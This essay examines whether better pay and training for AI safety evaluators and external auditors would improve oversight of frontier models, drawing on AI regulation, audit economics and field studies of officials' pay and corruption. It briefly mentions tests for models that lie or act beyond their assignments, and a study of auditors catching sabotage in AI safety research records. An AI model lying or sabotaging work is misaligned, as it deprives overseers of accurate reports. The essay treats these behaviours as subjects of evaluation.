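# Does raising the pay and training of AI safety staff and auditors improve oversight?

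## Who checks AI models for danger, and what would better oversight mean?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and use the results when deciding whether to release a model. The testing is done by in-house evaluators and external auditors. An in-house evaluator is an employee of the developer whose job includes testing models for danger or judging whether they are safe to train or release. An external auditor is a person or body outside the developer that assesses its models or safety practices. An evaluator who reports bad news risks losing a salary and often shares, and an auditor risks losing a contract or access to the next model. It is not obvious that better pay or training would change what they report, or what the company does about it, if the rest of the organisation stayed the same.

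### What the two groups do

Both groups use much the same tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which evaluators give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Some assessments cover the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

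Before a release, in-house evaluators run such tests, check whether the safeguards hold, and pass their findings to whoever decides on the launch. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on AI developers, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the launch of a new frontier model and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. After release, the work shifts to watching for incidents. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law comes close to describing an in-house evaluator when it defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", though LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the category's boundaries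 remain ambiguous.

AI developers largely control what external auditors assess, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Outside testing before release can still be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested unreleased models and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Oversight after release was weaker. The same paper reports that at the end of 2025, most outside assessments were one-off, and companies often updated a system without letting outsiders reassess it. The earlier findings may not hold for the updated version.

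Much of this work falls somewhat short of an audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve that word for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They judged that no leading AI developer was yet audited in this full sense, with deep access to non-public information. OpenAI later announced, in November 2026, agreements with four embedded assessors, meaning external auditors with employee-like access to a developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) disputes that their access goes that far.

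### Finding, reporting, acting

Oversight by AI safety staff or auditors requires someone to find the problem, report it truthfully, and get an organisation to act on the report.

In a hypothetical example, a developer is about to launch a model that will write working malware for anyone who asks in Welsh. Oversight could fail in three ways. First, the evaluator might test only in English and honestly report that she found nothing. Second, she might test in Welsh and get the malware, but report it as a minor translation issue because her team has already delayed two launches this year. In both cases, her managers would have postponed the launch if they had known how serious the problem was. Third, she might describe the malware plainly and the managers might launch anyway. Users get the same model in all three cases. A course in multilingual testing would have helped in the first case but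 not in the third.

Accounting researchers have long combined finding and reporting in one measure. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, trace one of the field's two most cited definitions to DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. A company's published accounts go to investors, who can sell their shares. An in-house safety report goes to the managers who want to launch, so for AI it makes sense to add a factor for action:

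P(problem fixed) = P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(acted on, if reported)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The developer then fixes 27% of its problems. Training that lifts the chance of finding a problem from 0.6 to 0.8 raises that share to 36%, a gain of nine percentage points. If managers act on only one report in ten, the same training raises the share from 5.4% to 7.2%, a gain of only 1.8 points.

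The formula oversimplifies in at least two ways. First, its factors affect each other. An evaluator who expects her managers to ignore her reports may stop writing them, and eventually stop looking for problems. Second, the formula leaves out false alarms. Truthful reporting includes saying that a model is fine when it is, and a scheme that doubled the number of reported problems by filling reports with trivia would make oversight worse.

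Each step can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the evaluator's skill or character. Finding risks depends on access to the model, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that auditors who see only a model's outputs detect fewer of its risks. Whether those risks are reported depends on who controls the text. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control in 2026 over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and did not seek approval over whole reports.

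### Five levers that people often treat as one

"Pay safety staff more" and "train auditors better" can each mean several different changes.

- The level of pay is how much the job brings in. For conduct, the more telling figure is often the pay premium, the difference between what a job pays and what its holder could earn elsewhere, since that is what a dismissed person loses.
- The form of pay may be salary, bonus or equity. Equity pay consists of company shares or options, and its value depends on the company's success.
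- Pay may also be tied to something: the firm's profit, a launch date, the number of problems found, or whether a later check confirms the report. A fixed salary is tied to none of these.
- Technical training teaches people to find problems, for example by designing better tests or reading a model's internal workings.
- Ethics training aims at noticing that a situation calls for a report, and at being willing to make one.

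A single decision can affect oversight in two opposing ways. A developer that gives its evaluators a large grant of shares raises their pay, but also gives them a personal stake in the launch going ahead. The same sum in salary would not create that stake, so a study of "higher pay" that combined the two would be hard to interpret.

It is also hard to decide what pay should depend on. Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result of the audit, but they consider this too weak a safeguard because the auditor may still suspect that future work depends on a favourable finding. One suggestion in the discussion of *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite approach. Evaluators would be paid nothing until strong proof showed them correct, and would then receive a huge prize. The objection there is that competent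 people without other income could not afford to take the job.

Different types of training are judged by different outcomes. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed ethical problems in technology design with role-playing AI agents. Participants' scores for awareness of ethical issues rose between surveys taken before and after the discussions, with a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 1.43, where researchers commonly call 0.8 large. People probably need to be aware of a problem before they can report it, but higher awareness scores don't show that they would tell a manager to delay a launch.

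### Competence, independence, accountability and retaliation

Competence is the skill and knowledge needed to find a problem. Technical training improves competence more directly than it does the other three conditions, though higher pay might also raise competence by attracting more capable people.

Assessors are independent when they can report a problem without the assessed party controlling their pay, job or future work. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, sets a strict standard for outside assessors, who must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach their conclusions free from its control. Control over an auditor's questions can matter as much as control over its funding. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of Pymetrics, a hiring-software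 vendor that helped frame the questions its own auditors would ask.

An employee can't meet the European definition, but some employees can be more independent than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a department that reports directly to the board, so its staff wouldn't answer to the managers whose work they check. Brundage and colleagues consider such departments, on their own, too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. Both positions seem right, because a board may reasonably trust its internal auditors' reports on the product team, while the public has less reason to trust their reports on the board itself.

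Accountability covers the checks and consequences for making a false report and for ignoring a true one. Discussions of auditing tend to focus on false reports. California law partly addresses both. A large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The penalty applies to the company, not the individual evaluator. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. These duties make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a report, but they do not specify how it must respond.

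Retaliation is the loss of pay, promotion, assignments or employment for reporting bad news. The European code also includes legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments. The employer's motive is hard to establish. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Colleagues have to guess which account is true, and their guess may affect what they report next more than their salary does.

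### What evidence from other fields can show

No known trial inside an AI developer has tested any of the five levers. The closest published work is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), in which 25 people carried out 104 audits of AI safety research records, looking for sabotage. The researchers did not pay auditors for successful detection or randomise incentive schemes, so they could not measure the effect of a bonus. Every auditor learned the right answer after each final submission. This feedback may have made them better at later audits, but the study had no comparison group that went without it.

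The measured effects of pay and training therefore come from environmental inspection, policing, accounting, banking and aircraft certification. How well these results apply to AI depends a good deal on whether someone can repeat the original measurement. At a factory, a second inspector can return unannounced, take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with the auditor's. This check, called a backcheck, lets an employer reward accuracy. Part of an AI evaluator's report can be checked the same way. If she writes that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, a colleague can rerun those tasks on the same saved version.

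A backcheck establishes only that a test result is reproducible, not that the model is safe to release. Under the European code, a result is "reproducible" if others can obtain it again and has "external validity" if it is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. The sabotage researchers expect a similar gap in real use, where the truth behind a suspicious result would probably stay unresolved, so there would be nothing to score the auditor against.

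The effect of higher pay also depends on the kind of temptation. A police or customs officer who files a false report has often taken a bribe from someone other than their employer, so higher pay from the employer competes with the bribe. An in-house AI evaluator usually faces something closer to loyalty. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink, and pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. For external auditors, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists repeat contracts, shares in the assessed company and the hope of a later job there, any of which can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud. In these cases the money and the pressure come from the same source, so a finding that better-paid officials take fewer bribes may not apply at all, and higher pay could even weaken oversight.

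Oversight also depends on the supply of skilled people. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), which draws on case studies from other industries, treats how specialised the skills are as one of the conditions that determine who should audit. In AI, the skills needed vary by task. Gomez and colleagues judge that tests of the model itself need scarce AI safety specialists, that checks on access controls and monitoring can draw on ordinary IT and security auditors, and that reviews of governance can use established methods. Evidence from accounting should therefore transfer better to a review of how a company approves its launches than to tests for hidden behaviour in a model. Many of the specialists hold shares in the leading developers, so a strict rule on independence could leave too few competent auditors. Higher pay may not ease that shortage much in the short run, since a developer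 that doubles its evaluators' salaries may hire the people who would otherwise have audited it.

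## Why might higher pay change what an evaluator reports?

Higher pay could deter evaluators from hiding problems, because they would have more to lose if someone found out. It could also change who takes the job and who stays. Or it could increase effort, because people feel grateful or because the money buys time to do the work properly. Economists have worked out the deterrence argument in the most detail, but for AI evaluators, having more to lose can also discourage reporting problems.

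### Having more to lose

The standard model goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, restate it for a single year before testing it on salary data from Hong Kong. An official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere, so the pay premium is w − v. Someone offers him a bribe b. If he refuses, he keeps w. If he accepts, there is a probability p that his employer catches and dismisses him, and he then forfeits the bribe and earns v. Otherwise he keeps both salary and bribe. He cares only about his expected income, so the smallest bribe worth taking is the one that makes the two choices equal:

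w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides and rearranging gives p(w − v) = (1 − p)b. The left side is what he expects to lose by taking the bribe, and the right side is what he expects to gain. Hence:

b = (w − v)p/(1 − p)

Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000, could earn $200,000 elsewhere, and has a 20% chance of losing her job if she hides a finding. (These numbers are invented.) She reports honestly unless hiding the finding is worth more than $50,000 to her ($200,000 × 0.2/0.8). If her salary rises to $600,000 and her outside wage stays the same, the gap between the two doubles, and so does the threshold, to $100,000.

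Pay and checks can substitute for each other in this model, at least in theory. With a 1% chance of dismissal, a $50,000 threshold would require a premium of $4.95 million. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017), which applies the model to auditors as well as police, describes Becker and Stigler's proposal for funding such a premium. The government would charge an entry fee for the job, so that the worker earns no more than the market wage overall. It could then make checks very rare and still deter bribery. Olken objects that high entry fees would encourage the state to fire workers without cause.

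People can easily overestimate p, because it requires both discovery and punishment. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, the government told some randomly chosen villages that it would certainly audit their road projects, when the usual chance was 4%. Missing spending on the main road items fell from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of it was poor paperwork rather than proof of theft. An AI evaluator who describes a dangerous result in bland language would be hard to punish for much the same reason. Her managers may also not want to dismiss her if they wanted the launch themselves.

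### When an honest report can also cost the job

In the published model, an honest official keeps his job for certain. An evaluator who reports that a model is unsafe may not. The following extension is not part of Becker and Stigler's model. It adds a probability q that she loses her job for an honest report, so that honesty has an expected value of qv + (1 − q)w instead of w. Setting this equal to the value of concealment gives:

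b = (w − v)(p − q)/(1 − p)

With q at zero, this is the original formula. The table keeps p at 0.2 and v at $200,000.

| Chance of losing the job for an honest report (q) | Threshold with a $200,000 premium | Threshold with a $400,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.3 | −$25,000 | −$50,000 |

A negative threshold means that she hides the finding even if nobody offers her anything to do so. At −$25,000, hiding it would have to become $25,000 less attractive before she would report it. Doubling her premium then strengthens her incentive to hide the finding, because reporting it would put a better-paid job at risk. Higher pay helps only if p is greater than q, meaning that concealment is riskier for her than honesty.

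Even where higher pay helps, it may be an expensive solution. At q = 0.1, an extra $200,000 a year raises the threshold from $25,000 to $50,000. Removing the risk of dismissal for honest reports raises it by the same amount at the original salary. Paying well and checking rarely also stops working when honest reports can lead to dismissal. If that risk is 5% and the developer lets p fall below 5%, the pay premium gives evaluators a reason to keep quiet.

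Neither probability is known for any AI developer. There is some reason to worry about q, since managers see an honest report at once, while a hidden finding comes out only if somebody reruns the test or the model causes harm. Accounting offers a rough parallel. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite research in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) showing that a client is more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe linked adverse opinions on companies' internal controls to 2.8% lower growth in an audit firm's client list and 4.2% lower fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. Firms known for strictness recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions, which makes it more plausible that clients were avoiding strict auditors.

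Companies may also punish auditors for stopping them from making their accounts look better than they should. Eric Lohwasser's research, summarised in Colorado State University's *Companies that miss earnings expectations are more likely to fire their auditors* (2023), found that companies dismissed their auditors more often when reported earnings had fallen just short of analysts' forecasts. Correlations like these suggest that q is above zero for auditors, but not that it is above p. An audit firm that loses a few per cent of its fees is also much better off than an employee who loses her only job.

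### What tempts an evaluator when nobody offers a bribe

For an AI evaluator, b is whatever she gains from concealment beyond keeping her job, such as her managers' approval, a promotion, a launch bonus or more valuable shares. Suppose she owns $2 million of company shares and believes a delayed launch would cut their price by 3%. Concealment is then worth $60,000 to her, more than the $50,000 threshold in the first example, even though nobody has offered her a bribe.

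The official in the model forfeits the bribe when his employer catches him, but a dismissed evaluator may keep shares she already owns, along with any gain from the launch. If she keeps the whole gain, the formula no longer divides by (1 − p), and the threshold in the first example falls from $50,000 to $40,000.

In the model, a higher salary raises the threshold, provided p exceeds q, but does not change the temptation, while more shares raise both. A bonus for reports that a later check confirms would work differently, because it rewards accuracy directly instead of relying on the fear of losing a good job.

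### An auditor with many clients

An external auditor's earnings from a client give it a reason to please that client, while its earnings from other clients give it a reason to report honestly. Simunic and Stein (1986) summarise this argument, made by DeAngelo, in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditors compete for a new client by charging less than the first year's work costs them. They recover the loss in later years, when knowing the client's business makes the audit cheaper to do. The surplus in those later years is the auditor's pay premium, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves, which gives the client a hold over the auditor. The surplus from all the other clients acts as a bond, which the auditor would lose if word got out that it had covered up for one of them.

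Suppose each client brings an auditor a surplus of $1 million. An honest report carries a 30% risk of losing that client, while concealment carries a 5% risk of being exposed and losing every client. An auditor with one client expects to lose $300,000 by being honest and only $50,000 by concealing, so it has a financial incentive to conceal. With ten clients, the expected loss from honesty is still $300,000, but the expected loss from concealment rises to $500,000, so the same surplus per client gives the auditor an incentive to report honestly.

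The accounting record offers some support for this. *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?* (Lennox, 1999) found that large auditors' reports were more accurate and gave better warning of financial distress, after controlling for differences between their clients. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies that might be in distress, auditors were more likely to warn that the larger clients might not survive, even though auditors have more income at stake with those clients and so more reason to go easy on them. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations. Simunic and Stein were more cautious about the theory, noting that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience as it assumes.

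Moore and colleagues argue that an audit firm may be able to withstand the loss of one client when the partner in charge of that client can't, because the partner's career depends on individual accounts. The bond then protects the firm's reputation but does little to change the incentives of the person who signs the report.

### Who applies, and who stays

The best evidence for selection is an experiment in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013). In 2011, Mexico's federal government recruited community development agents for 167 of the country's most marginalised municipalities. It advertised the job at 106 recruitment sites, each randomly assigned to offer either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. Applicants then took an exam that measured their reasoning, personality and motivation.

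The higher salary attracted more able people. They scored about half a point higher on a reasoning test, or 0.19 standard deviations, and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs. The higher salary also made recruitment easier, raising the share of selected candidates who accepted by 15 percentage points, from 43% at the lower salary.

A common worry is that higher pay attracts people who care less about the work. Dal Bó and colleagues show why this can happen but doesn't have to. When pay is low, people with better offers elsewhere apply only if they value public service. If ability and motivation are unrelated, raising the wage attracts able people who care less, and average motivation falls. If able people also tend to be more motivated, both ability and motivation can rise. In Mexico, applicants at the better-paid sites scored slightly higher on public service motivation.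 Other measures were mixed, and these applicants were about ten percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year.

The experiment provides much less evidence about honesty. The higher salary had no detectable effect on either of the exam's two measures of integrity. Those measures were questionnaire answers from people who wanted a job, and the agents' task was to find out what communities needed, not to report bad news about their employer. The result makes it plausible that better pay would attract AI evaluators who find more problems, but it gives no reason to expect that they would be more willing to report them.

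Higher pay also attracts people who could earn more elsewhere, which weakens its deterrent effect. When the Mexican government offered 1,250 pesos more, it drew applicants whose previous wages were 820 pesos higher. If previous wages are a fair guide to what people could earn elsewhere, the job's premium over their alternatives rose by only about 430 pesos, a third of the raise. Similarly, a more sought-after evaluator loses less if the developer fires her. She therefore has less reason to fear being caught hiding something, but she is also freer to report honestly when that is the riskier choice.

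Pay also affects who stays. An evaluator whose managers ignore her may remain because no other job pays as well. The company keeps her skills, but she has a growing reason not to provoke those managers.

### Whether better-paid people do more work

The effort argument is plausible for external auditors, whose fees pay for hours, but even for them a higher fee may not mean a more thorough audit. Simunic and Stein treat an audit fee as price multiplied by the quantity of auditing, so a fee can double because the auditor tests twice as much or because each hour costs twice as much. Only the extra testing gives the auditor more chances to find a problem.

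How much time a salaried evaluator has for testing usually depends more on the launch schedule than on her pay. If she has four days to test a model, doubling her salary won't give her more time. Spending the same money on a second evaluator might do more good.

The effect of gratitude is harder to predict. An evaluator who feels generously treated may test more carefully in return, or she may return the favor to the managers who approved her raise by not delaying their launch. Her choice probably depends on what she thinks they want from her.

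### Conscience, reputation and honest mistakes

Most people don't decide whether to tell the truth by expected income alone. Suppose that getting away with concealment would trouble an evaluator as much as losing $40,000. With a 30% risk of dismissal for honesty, this raises her threshold from −$25,000 to $15,000, so she reports unless something worth more than $15,000 tempts her. Doubling her premium lowers the threshold to −$10,000, and she then keeps quiet even with no temptation. She would still report after the pay rise if concealment troubled her more than losing $50,000 would.

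Reputation can also help. The formula assumes that she would earn the same elsewhere whether she lost her job for honesty or for hiding a danger. If being caught hiding a danger cut her outside wage to $100,000, while being fired for honesty left it at $200,000, the threshold at q = 0.3 would rise from −$25,000 to zero. This depends on other employers learning what happened and preferring the honest evaluator.

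People tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a certain one, which discourages auditors from reporting honestly. Moore and colleagues observe that an auditor who gives bad news immediately loses income and standing, while one who stays silent faces a penalty that may never come. Deterrence may therefore be weaker than the formula implies, even when p is well above q.

The most serious problem for deterrence is that an evaluator may not know she is concealing anything. Moore and colleagues argue that unconscious bias among auditors is probably far more common than deliberate corruption. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and judge the evidence against it more harshly, while believing they are being fair. The evaluator who called the Welsh malware a minor translation issue might have believed it. If she did, a larger penalty for lying would give her little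 reason to change her judgement.

Such errors can build on each other. Moore and colleagues suggest that an auditor might let a borderline accounting practice pass one year, then accept a slightly worse one the next because objecting would mean admitting the first mistake. After a few years, the auditor and client would be hiding their past conduct together. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An AI evaluator who approved one model after a limited test could find it similarly awkward to demand a fuller test of its successor.

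Higher pay is supposed to make an auditor careful, but it may cause bias if it depends on keeping a client. *Contingent economic rents* reports an experiment in which 73 partners from four of the then Big Five accounting firms judged a case. The researchers varied whether the firm had offered a low initial fee to win the client and whether it earned other revenue from the client. Income that depended on keeping the client strengthened the partners' wish to keep that client and led them to read the evidence more favourably before they reached a decision.

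Rewarding objectivity may not remove bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that ties to an interested party influenced people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The private and public judgements agreed, which suggests the participants believed what they said.

Moore and colleagues (2006) have more hope for making auditors answer quickly to experts inside their own firm whose respect they need and whose opinions they can't easily guess. Arthur Andersen had a group meant to do this, but the firm's most senior people overruled its recommendations about the Enron account.

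## What happened when officials' pay rose?

If the fear of losing a good job keeps officials honest, a pay rise should reduce bribery where employers catch and dismiss corrupt staff, and do little where they don't. The evidence looks mixed. Bris and colleagues list eleven earlier studies that compared pay and corruption within a single country. Five found less corruption where pay was higher, two found more, two found no effect, and two found effects that varied. Differences in enforcement might explain some of this disagreement. Studies from Ghana, Buenos Aires and Hong Kong are useful because they describe how each place enforced its rules. None of them could measure an official's chance of getting caught, so ranking the three places by enforcement is a matter of judgement.

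### Higher pay without extra enforcement

In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, historically its worst-paid public servants, partly to stop them taking bribes on the roads. Other public workers moved to the same pay scale without comparable rises, and many of them protested. The government did not increase enforcement of anti-corruption laws.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, measured what happened next on the road from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Between 2006 and 2012, truck drivers in a survey recorded every stop, how long it lasted, how much they paid and which kind of official they paid. The analysis covers 2,147 trucks and 47,383 stops. About three quarters of the stops were in Ghana, where the average stop took eight minutes and cost the driver just under a dollar.

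The researchers compared changes in police behaviour with changes among Ghanaian customs officers, who worked the same road but got no such rise. Relative to customs stops, police stops lengthened by 1.6 minutes, or 19%, which the researchers read as extra effort to extract a bribe. The average payment per stop rose by 25 cents, or about 25%. When they added officials in Burkina Faso to the comparison, the estimated rise in payments grew to about a third. The estimated increase in stop length stayed much the same but became less statistically certain.

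The number of bribes per trip did not detectably change after the pay rise, although police let drivers go without paying at 19% of stops, up from 10% before. Police also stopped each truck more often, adding about 0.7 stops to an average of 8.5. Total payments rose, and since the average payment includes stops where drivers paid nothing, those who did pay must have paid considerably more than before.

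Part of this pattern fits the deterrence argument. Bribes of one cedi, the most common amount, became rarer, while payments of zero and two cedis became more common. An officer with more to lose might well stop taking bribes too small to justify the risk. The researchers had heard of drivers with valid papers getting officers fired, so there was some risk. But deterrence doesn't explain why police stopped more trucks and spent longer on each one.

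Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the rise changed what officers felt they ought to earn. In their account, people work harder when their income falls short of a target, and the new salary raised the target by more than it raised income. The researchers credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the rise had made policemen "more important" people who needed the incomes of important people.

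The researchers also considered whether relatives had demanded more from better-paid officers. They doubted that family pressure alone could explain the results, because every truck in the survey had its papers in order and was therefore harder to extort. Another possible explanation was the reform's promise of better routes to promotion, which could have encouraged bribe-taking if superiors promoted the officers who collected the most. However, police sources suggested that this part of the reform had not yet started.

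The income-target explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the officers' targets. Stops may also have lasted longer because drivers who knew about the pay rise haggled harder, rather than because the police put in more effort. It may also matter that the police got a large rise when others didn't. Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin (2023), in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, argue from data on many countries that governments should combine higher public pay with policies on how wages are distributed.

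A strength of the design is that the same trucks met both police and customs officers on the same trip. Its main weakness is that Ghana raised the pay of all its police at once, so anything else that changed for them in mid-2010 would look like an effect of pay. Police bribes had also been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, but the researchers found no such divergence in the year just before the reform. They also found no effect when they tested for one as if the reform had happened a year earlier. When they kept only the data from July 2009 to December 2011, the rise in bribes barely changed but the increase in time fell by half. The study is therefore better evidence that doubling pay failed to reduce bribery than that it raised bribes by a quarter.

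*Pay for honesty?* (2008), a briefing from the anti-corruption resource centre U4, describes research that found a similar pattern in Venezuela, where hospitals with better-paid purchasing managers also paid more for medical supplies. Staff put the chance of detecting graft at only 31%, and 40% of hospitals said they had never investigated it. The researchers suspected that some hospital directors were colluding with their purchasing managers. If so, the high salaries may have been rewards for accomplices rather than a cause of the corruption.

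### When the risk of an audit changed

The Buenos Aires evidence comes from one hospital system, where the threat of an audit rose and then faded. In September 1996 the city's health secretariat ordered its 33 public hospitals to report what they paid for basic supplies such as syringes and saline solution. Each hospital bought its own supplies, and the highest price for the average product was 4.8 times the lowest. Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000), in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*, analysed 1,850 purchases of 15 products that varied little in quality.

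The prices hospitals paid fell by about 12% in the month when the secretariat first asked for the figures, although the estimate for that single month is imprecise. By December they were down 13%. The secretariat did not send hospitals a comparison of their prices until October, so the early fall can't have come from buyers learning about cheaper suppliers. It is more likely that buyers were worried about what the secretariat would do with the data.

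The researchers also estimated each purchasing manager's pay premium, which few studies of corruption do. They asked all 33 managers about their salary, education and experience, then used a household survey to estimate what similar people earned elsewhere. The average salary was $1,295 a month, of which $371 was premium. If the fear of losing that premium deterred kickbacks, hospitals whose managers had larger premiums should have paid lower prices. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between premiums and prices. They favor the explanation that managers saw no risk of losing their jobs. The city never investigated or removed a manager because of the price data.

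Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied the same hospitals and divided the crackdown into phases. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their original level. In the first phase, when managers could expect the most auditing, higher wages did not lower prices further. In the last phase, when the researchers judged auditing to be at an intermediate level, paying a manager 10% more lowered the prices paid for supplies by at least 2%.

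Higher pay did not steadily become more effective as audits became more likely, which fits the deterrence argument. Under that argument, pay can matter most when the risk of losing the job is moderate. A manager who is almost certain to be fired for taking a kickback has reason to behave even if his pay premium is small, and one who runs no risk can ignore even a large premium.

The study is suggestive but rests on little data. It covered only 33 purchasing managers, and the records that Schargrodsky and colleagues describe include only one month, August 1996, from before the policy began. The two papers are also hard to reconcile. The earlier one attributes the lack of a wage effect to the lack of punishment, but the later one finds a wage effect in the last months of the crackdown, when the city had still punished nobody. Managers may have still feared an audit that never came, or the result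 may depend on how the researchers divided the period. High prices can also come from careless buying as well as kickbacks, so better-paid managers may have become more diligent rather than more honest.

### Higher pay under strict enforcement

Enforcement was far stricter in Hong Kong, which set up its Independent Commission Against Corruption in 1974. The law made it a crime for officials to hold more wealth than their salaries could explain, and put the burden of proof on them. Prosecutors did not have to link a payment to a particular favour. Convicted officials lost their jobs and the bribes, and normally went to prison. Complaints from the public tripled within two years of the commission's creation, and people became more willing to give their names.

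Bris and colleagues followed 90 government departments from 1974 to 2019, a period with 41,540 complaints, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. They compared departments within the same year to hold citywide enforcement constant. They also allowed for differences in departments' opportunities for corruption, which they measured roughly by the number of times the commission had reviewed each department's procedures.

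A 10% rise in a department's average pay was followed about three years later by 2% fewer prosecutions and 10–18% fewer convictions. The researchers looked for a delayed effect because, in about 70% of the cases they could date, court proceedings came three years after the corruption began. The total amount officials took or asked for in bribes also fell by 4–5%.

The relationship did not hold throughout. When the researchers repeated part of the analysis on successive 15-year periods, many of those between the early 1990s and the late 2000s showed more corruption where pay was higher. Britain handed Hong Kong back to China during that time, in 1997. Enforcement did not weaken, as the commission had about four investigators per 1,000 civil servants until 1993 and six by 2002. But the share of people who considered the commission's work effective fell by almost 20 percentage points between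 1993 and 2000, and there were fears that some people would make what money they could and leave before the handover.

Bris and colleagues conclude that pay deters corruption only while people believe that enforcement will last. They checked whether pay cuts and freezes could explain the change instead, but the timing did not fit. Their explanation is reasonable, but they formed it after seeing an odd result, and the opinion surveys covered the general public rather than the officials deciding whether to take bribes. The 15-year periods also overlap heavily, so a run of them with the wrong sign is closer to one failure than to many independent ones.

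A more basic problem is that the study measures pay by dividing each department's pay bill by its number of staff, so the average rises when a department replaces clerks with engineers, even if nobody gets a raise. Hong Kong also set civil service pay using private-sector surveys, so general raises probably matched what officials could have earned elsewhere and left their pay premium about the same. Much of the measured difference between departments could therefore reflect changes in who worked there. The researchers controlled for permanent differences between departments, but that doesn't remove the effect of a changing mix of staff.

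The conviction figures also need to be read with care. There were 933 convictions across roughly 2,650 yearly department records, or about one for every three records, so one or two extra cases can produce a very large percentage change. This may partly explain why convictions appear to respond so much more than prosecutions. The police accounted for 45% of all convictions, and the results for the police alone depended on which other factors the researchers included.

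Enforcement may not explain the whole difference between Ghana and Hong Kong, because the two places differed in many other ways, including the size of the pay rises and how poor the officials were to begin with. The changes over time within Buenos Aires and within Hong Kong are better evidence that enforcement matters, because more of the background stayed the same. Both changes were in the direction that the deterrence argument predicts, though neither result settles the matter alone.

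### Effort without a question of honesty

A study in Indonesia tested more cleanly whether people work harder when they earn more. The government was permanently doubling teachers' base salaries, and *Double for nothing?* (De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2018) used an experiment that brought the rise forward in randomly chosen schools. The experiment affected more than 3,000 teachers and 80,000 students in a nationally representative sample of schools.

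After two years and again after three, de Ree and colleagues found no improvement in their measures of teachers' effort and no effect on what students learned. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence about cause than the three bribery studies. The result counts against the idea that staff repay generous treatment with better work, at least when the pay rise comes without conditions.

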